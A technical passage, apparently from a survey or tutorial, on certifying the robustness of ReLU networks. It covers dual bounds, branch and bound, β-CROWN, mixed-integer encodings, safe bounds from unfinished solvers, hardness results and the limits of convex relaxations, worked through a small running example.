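Inside S no equation connects the variables, so each one has its own small minimization. Setting every λⱼ to 1 cancels the hⱼ. Setting μ₃ to 1 cancels z₃, which is never negative, and leaves −(x₁ + x₂ + 2), whose minimum is −4. If μ₁ and μ₂ have the same value μ, their input terms cancel too. What remains is μz − max(0, z) for z₁ and again for z₂, each between −2 and 2. Its minimum is at one of the two ends, so

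D(μ) = 0.5 − 2·max(2μ, 2 − 2μ)

| μ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 |
| ¼ | −2.5 |
| ½ | −1.5 |
| 2 | −7.5 |

A solver that starts at μ = 0 has the interval bound of −3.5 and reaches the LP's −1.5 at μ = ½. If it stops halfway, at μ = ¼, it has a valid bound of −2.5. Even μ = 2, a very poor choice, gives a valid bound on the margin. Since a step can overshoot like this, the solver should keep the best bound it has found.

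Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the dual problem is convex and that, for ReLU networks, its best value equals the minimum of Ehlers's LP. They solve it with a subgradient method, a form of gradient search for functions with kinks. The search is unconstrained because all the multipliers belong to equality constraints and can take any value. The method also works for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, because the dual splits into a separate problem for each neuron.

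Backward substitution fits the same framework. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as evaluating a dual function at a single point, usually not the best one. In the example, that point is μ = (½, ½, 1), the same three numbers that Wong and Kolter's backward pass produces.

The slopes in α-CROWN also correspond to multipliers. The triangle relaxation has two lower sides, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1, and each has its own multiplier. Wang and colleagues show that α is the slope-1 side's multiplier divided by the sum of the two. Keeping α between 0 and 1 is therefore the same as keeping both multipliers non-negative, so α-CROWN can stop after any step and still give a valid bound.

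Weak duality also lets a solver ignore most of a very large set of constraints. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses a tighter relaxation that can have exponentially many inequalities, each with its own multiplier. One of its solvers keeps a small set of multipliers and leaves the rest at zero. Zero is an allowed value, so the bound is valid at every step, and adding multipliers can tighten it.

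### Branch and bound

However long it runs, a dual solver cannot do better than the best bound its relaxation allows. Branch and bound can, because it divides the perturbation region into smaller cases, and the relaxation is usually tighter in each. The algorithm keeps a list of cases with a lower bound for each, and starts with one case, the whole region. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an undecided case, for example the one with the lowest bound.
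2. Split it into two cases that together cover it. The verifier can halve the range of one input, or take an unstable neuron and require z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other. The neuron is then linear in both.
3. Bound the margin from below in each new case with a relaxation. Running the network at some input in the region also gives an upper bound.
4. Prune the cases that need no more work. If the aim is to prove robustness, these are the cases with a positive lower bound. If the aim is the exact minimum, they are the cases whose lower bound is at or above the best upper bound.

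The overall lower bound is the smallest lower bound among all current cases, open and closed. It is valid at every moment because the cases always cover the region. The first case is the region itself, and every split replaces a case with two that cover it. The input with the smallest margin therefore lies in some case, and its margin is at least that case's lower bound, which is at least the overall lower bound.

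The proof also holds if the computation stops between steps 2 and 3. A bound for a case is valid for every part of that case, so each new case can use the bound of the case it was split from until it has its own. If a verifier cuts the optimization short in a new case and gets a worse bound than before the split, it can likewise keep the old one, so the overall bound never falls.

Programs usually delete closed cases, those with positive bounds, to save memory. This doesn't change the minimum bound while at least one open case has a bound of zero or below. Once no open cases remain, the property holds, but the program can give a specific positive lower bound on the margin only if it recorded the closed cases' bounds.

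Wang and colleagues' algorithm stops searching when the lower bound reaches zero, the upper bound falls below zero, the two bounds are close enough, or the list of cases reaches a size limit set by memory. Stopping at the size limit leaves the list intact, so the overall bound remains valid.

### Splitting the example network

Suppose that the verifier splits h₁ and leaves the limits on z₂ at −2 and 2. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ equals z₁, and only h₂ still needs its chord:

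m ≥ 4.5 − z₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) − z₃ = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5

When z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero, and the same calculation with x₁ and x₂ exchanged also gives −0.5. The overall bound therefore rises from −1.5 to −0.5.

Next, the verifier splits h₂ within the case z₁ ≥ 0. Both new cases are free of relaxation error. If z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, and if z₂ ≤ 0, it is 2.5 − 2x₁, so each case has a lower bound of 0.5. The overall bound doesn't move, because the case z₁ ≤ 0 still has a bound of −0.5. Splitting h₂ there as well gives 0.5 in all four cases, which is the exact minimum:

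| Stage | Bounds of the cases | Overall bound | Worst-case loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| h₁ split | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| h₂ also split where z₁ ≥ 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| h₂ split in both cases | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

A verifier that runs out of time in the second or third stage has a valid lower bound of −0.5 on the smallest margin. The margin could still be positive or negative, so the answer is "unknown", but this bound lowers the bound on the worst-case loss from 1.70 to about 0.97.

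The bound can also stay the same while the search makes progress. Between the second and third stages, for example, the verifier settles half of the remaining problem, but the reported bound does not change.

Recomputing the intermediate bounds after the first split would finish the proof sooner. In this network z₂ = −z₁, so z₂ ≤ 0 when z₁ ≥ 0, and z₂ ≥ 0 when z₁ ≤ 0. These limits make h₂ stable in both cases, and the bound is 0.5 at once. Bunel and colleagues tested a method that updates all the intermediate bounds after every split. They found that the gain doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bounds updated, and updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

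### Split constraints in β-CROWN

To recompute those limits, a verifier has to use the condition z₁ ≥ 0. An LP solver can add it as one more constraint. Ordinary backward substitution uses it only partly. It treats h₁ as linear but still minimizes over the whole region, including inputs that violate the condition. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds the condition with a multiplier. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from a lower bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because the subtracted term is never negative. Where z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead. Backward substitution then continues as usual, with slightly different coefficients and about the same amount of work.

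In the case z₁ ≥ 0 of the example, the upper limit on z₂ is

z₂ ≤ z₂ + βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 2·|1 − β|

With β = 0, the limit is 2, as before the split. With β = 1, the limit is 0, so h₂ is stable and the margin is at least 0.5. If the optimization stops at β = ½, the limit is 1, the chord for h₂ is (z₂ + 2)/3, and the margin is at least −1/6. The other case gives the same numbers by symmetry, so after one split, stopping at β = 0, ½ or 1 gives a valid overall bound of −0.5, −1/6 or 0.5, respectively.

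Wang and colleagues point out that their bound is sound even if the optimization hasn't converged, so in their experiments they run only 20 optimization steps and, after a split, update the intermediate bounds of only the split neurons. Optimizing the intermediate bounds together with the final bound, as in α-CROWN, also stays sound with the extra multipliers.

Stopping early can also hide that a case is empty. Two split conditions may contradict each other, so that no input satisfies both. The dual function then has no upper limit. A long enough optimization would push the bound above zero and close the case, but 20 steps may not be enough. If they aren't, the empty case stays on the list with a low bound, which can weaken the overall bound but can't make it false.

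The multipliers β also make the search complete. With N unstable neurons, there are at most 2ᴺ cases in which every neuron has a fixed sign. In each case the network is linear, the dual problem is concave in β, and its optimum is the exact minimum. Plain CROWN inside branch and bound lacks this guarantee because it can't detect contradictory splits, so Xu and colleagues had to call an LP solver to check for them. Wang and colleagues note that in practice the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before splitting every neuron.

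### The mixed-integer encoding

General-purpose solvers can run the same search if the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MIP), which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable a for each unstable neuron and replace h = max(0, z) with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

If a = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining condition in each case holds because l ≤ z ≤ u. The encoding is therefore exact, and the minimum of the MIP is the true minimum margin.

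The solver begins by letting every a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an LP. The third and fourth conditions then require

h/u ≤ a ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l)

A suitable a exists exactly when h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), meaning h is on or below the chord. The solver's first LP is therefore the triangle relaxation. In the example, its solution has a = ½ for both h₁ and h₂. Since ½ isn't a whole number, the solver branches on one of the two a variables, and setting it to 0 or 1 fixes the sign of that neuron's input. The solver can also add cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, so it may get a better bound before it branches.

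The limits l and u must be valid, but they don't need to be tight. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) explains that looser limits leave the formulation correct but can slow the solver down. It is therefore also safe to stop tightening the limits early. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, then use the slower LP only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. They stop refining as soon as one limit determines the sign, because the neuron then needs no binary variable.

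### The best bound and the best solution so far

A MIP solver that stops early returns both the value of the incumbent, which is the best solution found so far, and the best bound, which is the smallest lower bound among the cases. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a widely used commercial solver, notes that the best bound is valid at any time during the search. Gurobi's *Model Attributes* lists the two numbers as separate attributes, ObjVal for the current solution's value and ObjBound for the bound.

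A published log of MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues built, contains both numbers for a real network. Here the solver was minimizing the size of a perturbation that makes the network give a wrong answer:

| Time | Best solution so far | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 4.660 | 1.679 |
| 20 seconds | 4.660 | 2.044 |
| 22 seconds | 4.642 | 2.744 |
| 25 seconds | 4.642 | 3.675 |
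| 26.7 seconds | 4.642 | 4.642 |

If the run had stopped at 20 seconds, the best bound would have proved that no harmful perturbation is smaller than 2.044. The best solution would have proved only that a harmful perturbation of size 4.660 exists. It would have been wrong to report 4.660 as a safe distance, since the solver found a smaller harmful perturbation two seconds later.

The same distinction applies when the solver minimizes a margin. If the best solution found so far has a negative margin, it is a counterexample, because it comes from an actual input. A positive margin shows that the solver hasn't found a counterexample yet, but, like a failed attack, it doesn't certify that none exists.

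### When stopping early is not safe

Stopping a primal LP solver early gives no usable bound. A primal method lowers the objective while moving through points that satisfy the LP's constraints, so until it finishes, its objective is usually above the LP's minimum. In the example, the point x = (0, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 2 satisfies every constraint and has a margin of 2.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so 2.5 is not a valid lower bound. The objective isn't a reliable upper bound on the true minimum either, because the relaxation contains points that the network can't produce. The LP's solution has a margin of −1.5, which is below the true minimum.

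A dual solver's bound is guaranteed to be valid only while its multipliers stay in their permitted range. In the example, β-CROWN can compute a lower bound on z₂ for the case z₁ ≥ 0 by subtracting βz₁, which gives z₂ ≥ (1 + β)(x₂ − x₁) for every β ≥ 0. If a programming error let β fall to −1, the right-hand side would be zero, and the verifier would treat h₂ as always on in this case when it is always off. Implementations prevent such errors by moving each multiplier back into its permitted range after every step.

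A branch-and-bound verifier can report an invalid bound if it drops a case. Suppose a network's margin is 1 − h₁, with h₁ as before. If the verifier splits h₁, bounds the case z₁ ≤ 0 and drops the other to save memory, it will report a lower bound of 1, although the margin at the input (1, −1) is −1. The verifier can close a case as empty only if it has a proof that the case contains no inputs, so a timeout during that check doesn't justify dropping the case. Multipliers can also supply this proof by combining the constraints into a single inequality that no point within the variables' limits satisfies. Gurobi returns such multipliers on request for LPs that it finds infeasible.

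A run that ends before reaching the last rival class leaves some margins without a bound. Bounding the worst-case loss requires a bound on every margin, but interval propagation can supply the missing ones with little compute.

Errors in the intermediate bounds are harder to notice, because later computations rely on them. Let the margin be 1.5 − h₁, whose true minimum is −0.5. To find the upper limit on z₁, a solver maximizes x₁ − x₂ over the region. If it stops at the input (0.5, −0.5) and stores the value there, the limit is 1 instead of 2. The verifier then concludes that h₁ is at most 1 and certifies a margin of at least 0.5. Running the final stage to completion doesn't correct the error, because the false limit has already excluded the inputs where the margin is negative. By default, MIPVerify tightens its intermediate bounds with a MIP solver under a time limit of 20 seconds, so a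 solve can stop early in ordinary use. When that happens, the safe value to store is the solver's best bound.

### Repairing an unfinished dual solution

An LP solver can return multipliers that are only approximately admissible, because it stopped early or because of rounding. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed how to get a valid bound from them anyway. The preprint, *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (2002), gives the motivation: MIP solvers occasionally returned wrong solutions even to problems with small whole-number coefficients. The repair needs a finite upper limit on every variable. For the LP

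minimize c·v subject to Av = b and 0 ≤ v ≤ v̄

any vector of multipliers y satisfies

c·v = y·b + (c − Aᵀy)·v ≥ y·b − Σ max(0, (Aᵀy − c)ᵢ)·v̄ᵢ

The equality holds because Av = b. The usual dual problem requires Aᵀy ≤ c, which makes the sum on the right zero. If y violates any of these inequalities, the sum subtracts the most that each violation could lower the objective, given the upper limit on its variable. This is again weak duality, with the variables' limits kept inside the set S. The method suits a network's LP well because the perturbation region limits the inputs and the intermediate bounds limit every hidden neuron.

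The running example needs only one multiplier, p, applied to the chords of both h₁ and h₂. The terms in z₁ and z₂ cancel, and since h₃ is at most 4,

m ≥ 0.5 − 2p − (1 − p)(h₁ + h₂)

A dual problem that leaves out the upper limits on h₁ and h₂ requires p ≥ 1. The last term is then never negative, and the bound is 0.5 − 2p, which is −1.5 at p = 1. If the solver stops at p = 0.9, this formula gives −1.3, which is higher than the LP's minimum and so is not a valid bound for the LP. Since h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, the last term can lower the margin by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the corrected bound is −1.7. At p = 0, the uncorrected formula gives 0.5, which looks like a certificate although it doesn't use the chords. The corrected bound is −3.5, the same as from interval propagation.

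*Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes another repair, which uses a projection and a shift to change the multipliers themselves until they satisfy the dual constraints exactly. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a theorem by Jansson that also covers some variables without finite limits. When all the limits are finite, the theorem gives the same bound as Neumaier and Shcherbina's method.

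The signs in these formulas are easy to get wrong. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina printed for LPs with two-sided constraints. On a small portfolio problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed formula gave a lower bound of about −3,023, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gave about −18,963. Many papers had cited the original, but Guilbeau and colleagues noticed the mistake only because their branch-and-bound program produced contradictions. They also warn that solvers report multipliers with different sign conventions.

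### Verifiers that answer only yes or no

Many verifiers don't look for the minimum margin. Bunel and colleagues point out that branch and bound can start with an upper bound of zero, so that it immediately discards every case with a positive lower bound. The verifier can then replace the lower bound with a feasibility check, which adds the condition that the margin is zero or below and tests whether the relaxation still contains any points. If no points remain, the case holds no counterexample; otherwise, the verifier splits the case again.

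This saves work, but a verifier that stops early has only a list of undecided cases and no number to put into the formula for the worst-case loss. One way to get a number is to prove a weaker claim. In the running example, a verifier that has split only h₁ can't prove that m is positive, but it can prove that m + 1 is, because the relaxed margin is at least −0.5 in both cases. This shows that m > −1 and that the worst-case loss is below 1.32. Repeating the run with other constants would tighten the bound.

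## Mathematical limits on how tight convex bounds can be

Once a solver has reached the optimum of its relaxation, running it longer cannot improve the bound. In the running example that optimum is −1.5, while the true minimum margin is 0.5. Several theorems describe how large this relaxation gap can be, which methods share it and which can reduce it.

### Hardness

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a perturbation region contains an input for which a ReLU network violates a given property. Certification means proving that no such input exists, so some papers call it coNP-hard.

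A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true, and give a literal the value xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. Let the margin be

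m = Σ max(0, 1 − sum of the clause's literals) + Σ (xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1)) − ½

The first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the variables. Each term of the second sum is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, both sums are zero at that input and the margin is −½. If no assignment does, rounding every xᵢ of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes all three literals of some clause false. Before rounding, each of those literals equaled the distance between its variable and the value it was rounded to, so the clause's term is at least 1 minus the three distances. The second sum adds those distances back, so the two sums total at least 1 and the margin is at least ½. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

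A sound bound above −½ on such a network would prove that the formula has no solution. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, every polynomial-time method must therefore return −½ or less for some network whose true minimum is at least ½, leaving a gap of at least 1. Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the gap by the same constant. The triangle relaxation has this gap on every robust network of this kind, because setting all the inputs to ½ makes both relaxed sums zero, so the LP returns −½ for every formula.

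It is also hard to approximate the smallest adversarial distortion, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Weng and colleagues, who introduced Fast-Lin, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate this distortion to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. They used a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few sets as possible. Their result measures a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, so it does not directly cover ℓ∞ balls.

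Both hardness results concern the worst case. They don't rule out tight bounds on the networks that people actually train.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Interval propagation, Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN all relax one ReLU at a time, and Salman and colleagues proved that such methods share a limit. Their framework encloses each activation function on its interval l ≤ z ≤ u between a convex function below and a concave function above. The tightest choice is the convex hull of the function's graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle.

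With the intermediate bounds fixed, a verifier can bound the margin in three ways:

1. It can minimize the margin over the relaxed constraints.
2. It can maximize the dual of that relaxed problem.
3. It can maximize the dual of the original, nonconvex problem, as Dvijotham and colleagues do.

For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown that the third way reaches only the LP's minimum, although it looks stronger because it never replaces the ReLU. Salman and colleagues extend this result to other activations and prove that all three ways have the same optimum when they use the best relaxation of each activation.

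The first two agree by strong duality. For ReLU networks, this is the ordinary duality theorem for linear programs. For other activations, the proof assumes that the enclosing functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep they can be.

The second and third agree because a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull. For fixed multipliers, the dual of the original problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which minimizes a linear function of z and h over the activation's graph. Replacing the graph with its convex hull, the triangle, does not change any of these minimums. In the running example, each unstable neuron's minimum was at an end of its interval, where the ReLU and its chord are equal.

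This part of the proof assumes that each input of an activation layer affects only one of the layer's outputs. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, but max pooling meets it only if its windows don't overlap.

No choice of slopes or multipliers, and no faster optimizer, can therefore give a method of this kind a tighter bound than the triangle LP. This limit depends on the intermediate bounds, so Salman and colleagues define the strongest version by solving two LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before the final LP. Even α-CROWN can't beat this version, because its intermediate bounds are no tighter than those from the LPs in any layer. In their experiments, solving this strongest version closed only a small part of the gap.

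The theorem does not apply to branch and bound, which takes the minimum over several relaxed problems. The union of their feasible sets need not be convex, so it can follow the bent graph of a ReLU more closely than any single convex set. The theorem also does not apply to relaxations that use information outside the pair (z, h). The triangle LP encloses each ReLU using only the interval of its own z, so the enclosure does not reflect how the neurons of a layer depend on one another and on their common inputs.

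### A neuron's whole input vector

The triangle contains no information about which inputs produced z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) removes z and takes the convex hull of all the points (x, h) for a neuron h = max(0, w·x + b) whose inputs lie in a known box.

In the running example h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the hull replaces its chord with two inequalities:

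h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂

The chord, h₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2, is their average, so the pair is tighter. By symmetry h₂ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₁. Adding h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂ to h₂ ≤ 1 − x₁ gives

m ≥ 4.5 − (2 − x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ + 2) = 0.5

This is the exact minimum. Splitting the problem and relaxing h₁ and h₂ jointly are therefore not the only ways to close the gap.

For a general neuron, let Lᵢ be the end of the i-th input's range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and let Uᵢ be the other end. Choose a set I of inputs and one more input k. Let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. If ℓ(I) is zero or positive, but moving input k to its low end as well would make the value negative, then

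h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_k − L_k)/(U_k − L_k)

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ w·x + b and the limits on the inputs, describe the hull exactly.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The maximum is 2 for a neuron with two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 1.8 million for twenty. A solver doesn't need to list them all, because it can start with a few and add others when its current solution violates them. To find the most violated one, it ranks the inputs by how far each is from its low end, as a fraction of its range. It then adds inputs to I, starting with the smallest fraction, until it reaches an input k that would make ℓ negative. With sorting, this takes time proportional to n log n for n inputs, and a more careful version takes linear time. The whole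 relaxation can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with rational weights. The paper also gives a faster propagation algorithm that chooses each neuron's upper line from this family.

The hull's improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, suppose a neuron adds n inputs between −1 and 1, where n is even. If half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, then z = 0, and the chord allows h to be as large as n/2. The hull allows only the true value, h = 0, because this input is a corner of the box.

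Anderson and colleagues had already described the same hull using a mixed-integer encoding with one extra variable. De Palma, Behl and colleagues also use this hull as their relaxation, which has exponentially many inequalities, and solve it through its dual.

### Joint constraints and cutting planes

Another approach is to write inequalities that contain the outputs of several neurons. The choice of variables matters. In the running example z₂ = −z₁, so the real network can produce (h₁, h₂) = (2, 0) when z₁ = 2 and (0, 2) when z₁ = −2. Halfway between these two runs, z₁ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1. These are the false values in the LP's solution, so even the convex hull of z₁, z₂, h₁ and h₂ contains them. Relaxing h₁ and h₂ jointly helps only if the constraint also involves the inputs or h₃. One that works is

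h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≤ 4

It is true at every input, because the left side equals 2 + 2max(x₁, x₂). It immediately gives m ≥ 0.5.

This difference also separates two kinds of multi-neuron relaxation. The first, called k-ReLU, takes the hull of up to k unstable neurons and their own inputs z. It leaves out stable neurons such as h₃, so it can't improve the bound here. The second, which is stronger, keeps the layer's whole input vector.

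Joint hulls take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* computes joint constraints for only a few neurons and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest. It selects those neurons with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split, since those rules are already designed to find neurons whose relaxation is poor. The paper proves that if each new constraint follows from earlier valid ones, the resulting relaxation is sound and never looser than the single-neuron bounds it started from.

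Constraints of this sort are cutting planes, like those that a MIP solver adds. They can combine neurons from different layers, or include the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding. A verifier can also use one without an LP solver, by giving it a multiplier γ ≥ 0 as in β-CROWN. With the constraint above,

m ≥ 4.5 − 4γ − (1 − γ)(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

The triangle relaxation limits the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ to 6, so for γ between 0 and 1 the bound is −1.5 + 2γ. As γ increases, the bound rises from the LP's value of −1.5 to the exact minimum of 0.5. Stopping at γ = ½ gives a valid bound of −0.5.

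Finding useful cutting planes is the difficult part. They can come from a mixed-integer solver or from branching, but either source requires computation before the cuts can tighten any bounds.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues rewrote the ReLU with a quadratic equation. The equation h = max(0, z) holds exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. When the network runs on an actual input, the matrix equals vvᵀ, where v contains 1 and all the variables. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that specialized solvers can handle. The input limits also become quadratic, so −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 becomes x₁² ≤ 1.

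This rules out the LP's solution in the running example. Under the matrix condition, the entry for x₁² must be at least the square of x₁, so at x₁ = 1 that entry must equal 1. The same is true for x₂. Since both entries equal the squares of their inputs, the entry for h₁(x₁ − x₂) must be h₁ times zero. The quadratic equation then makes the entry for h₁² zero as well, so h₁ = 0.

The relaxation is still not exact. With h₃ treated as linear, its minimum is 2.5 − 2√2, or about −0.33, where x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂ all equal about 0.71:

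| Relaxation of the running example | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Triangle LP | −1.5 |
| Hull of h₁ and h₂ without the inputs | −1.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | −0.33 |
| Hull over each neuron's whole input vector | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 |

Which of these methods is tightest can depend on the network. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle LP is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, for example when each layer has only one neuron. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, cites a proof that the semidefinite relaxation is tight for any network with one hidden layer. That claim is too broad when applied to margins, because the running example has one hidden layer and a gap of about 0.83.

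Semidefinite solvers become slow on large networks. SDP-CROWN (2025) aims to keep some of the tightness of the semidefinite relaxation without running such a solver. It derives a linear bound from the relaxation. This bound links the neurons of a layer through their ℓ₂ norm, and ordinary bound propagation can use it directly.

### Functions that relaxations can bound exactly

Many different networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* therefore asks whether a function has any finite ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box. For continuous piecewise linear functions of one input, the paper and earlier work give these answers:

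| Relaxation | Increasing or decreasing functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Interval propagation fails to give exact bounds even for |x|. A tighter relaxation can give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. For convex functions, the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for an exponentially larger set of networks than DeepPoly does.

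With two inputs even the triangle fails, and the example is the maximum of two numbers. The natural network for it is max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the chord gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

which reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), although the true value there is 1.

The paper proves that no other finite network avoids the problem. A finite network has finitely many boundaries where a ReLU switches on or off, so near a suitable point on the diagonal x = y, each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. In a small box around that point, the proof replaces the network step by step with one that computes the same function and has bounds at least as tight. The final network has only one ReLU, which must be the one in the natural network. After rescaling, it has the error calculated above.

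The running example is a case of this theorem because its margin equals 2.5 − 2max(x₁, x₂), so no ReLU network that computes this margin has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is a little surprising, because the maximum never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

The theorem depends on the condition "on every box", because it is easy to build a network with exact bounds for one known box. On inputs between 0 and 1, for instance, 1 − max(0, 1 − max(x, y)) equals max(x, y), and the outer ReLU ensures that even interval propagation gives an upper limit of 1. The theorem also applies only to exact bounds. An earlier result cited in the paper shows that for any continuous function on a bounded closed region and any ε > 0, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. We can therefore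 conclude little from the theorem about how accurate a trained network with useful bounds can be.

The convex hull over a neuron's whole input vector bounds the maximum exactly on every box. It includes h and both inputs together, so a linear function such as y + h has the same maximum on the hull as on the values the network can actually produce.

### Hulls of whole layers

For a network with one hidden layer, a verifier could find the true minimum of a linear margin by minimizing it over the convex hull of the layer's inputs and outputs, which is the strongest joint relaxation. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that this is no longer true with more layers, even if the verifier computes the exact hull of every layer.

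Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, a first hidden layer

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and an output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which a second hidden layer computes. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). The hull of the possible values of u therefore contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No real input produces u = (1, 1), and the true minimum output is 1. The second layer's constraints can't remove the false point, because a layerwise relaxation has to enclose the second layer's behaviour on everything that the first hull allows.

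Multiplying the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues construct such a network for every convex polytope of inputs and every size of error. The error can also be arbitrarily large for relaxations that take the hull of several consecutive layers at once, whatever fixed fraction of the layers below 100% each hull covers. This is because the two parts of the example can be separated by enough layers that pass their values along unchanged that no group contains both parts. The proof extends to activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. Only the hull of the entire network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

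Rewriting the network can restore completeness. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any input region, every ReLU network has an equivalent network on which layerwise hulls give exact bounds. Their construction adds neurons to the hidden layers that copy the input forward, so the last layer keeps information that earlier hulls would otherwise lose. Each of these neurons applies a ReLU to an input minus its lower limit, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

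Adding the copies without changing the later layers would not fix the example above, because the hull would still contain x = (−1, 0) together with u = (1, 1), halfway between the two real runs. The later layers must also use the copies suitably. The theorem guarantees only that an equivalent network exists for the given region, and Mao and colleagues say that it does not directly yield a practical algorithm. Computing the hulls of the wider network may itself be intractable.

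Their other remedy is to divide the input region until each part remains a convex polytope after every layer. Layerwise hulls are then exact on each part. Interval bounds benefit less, since no finite division makes them exact for the network x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. Some part always contains a box with x₁ between p and 1 and x₂ between q and 1, where p and q are below 1. The interval upper limit on that box is 2 − p, which exceeds the true maximum of 1. Smaller boxes reduce the error, so interval bounds can still prove any upper limit strictly above 1.

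### Growth with depth and radius

In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) study how relaxation error changes with the size of the network and the perturbation region. They compare the original network with a "fully relaxed" one, which replaces every ReLU with the chord and is therefore a single linear function plus a constant. They measure the divergence between the two as the largest difference in output scores at the same input.

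The paper calls a description of the network "complete" if it includes every output the network can produce and "sound" if it includes no others. It therefore calls convex relaxations "complete, but unsound", the reverse of the usual terms. A certificate from such a relaxation is still valid, and the paper states that exact verification would also certify every region that the relaxation certifies.

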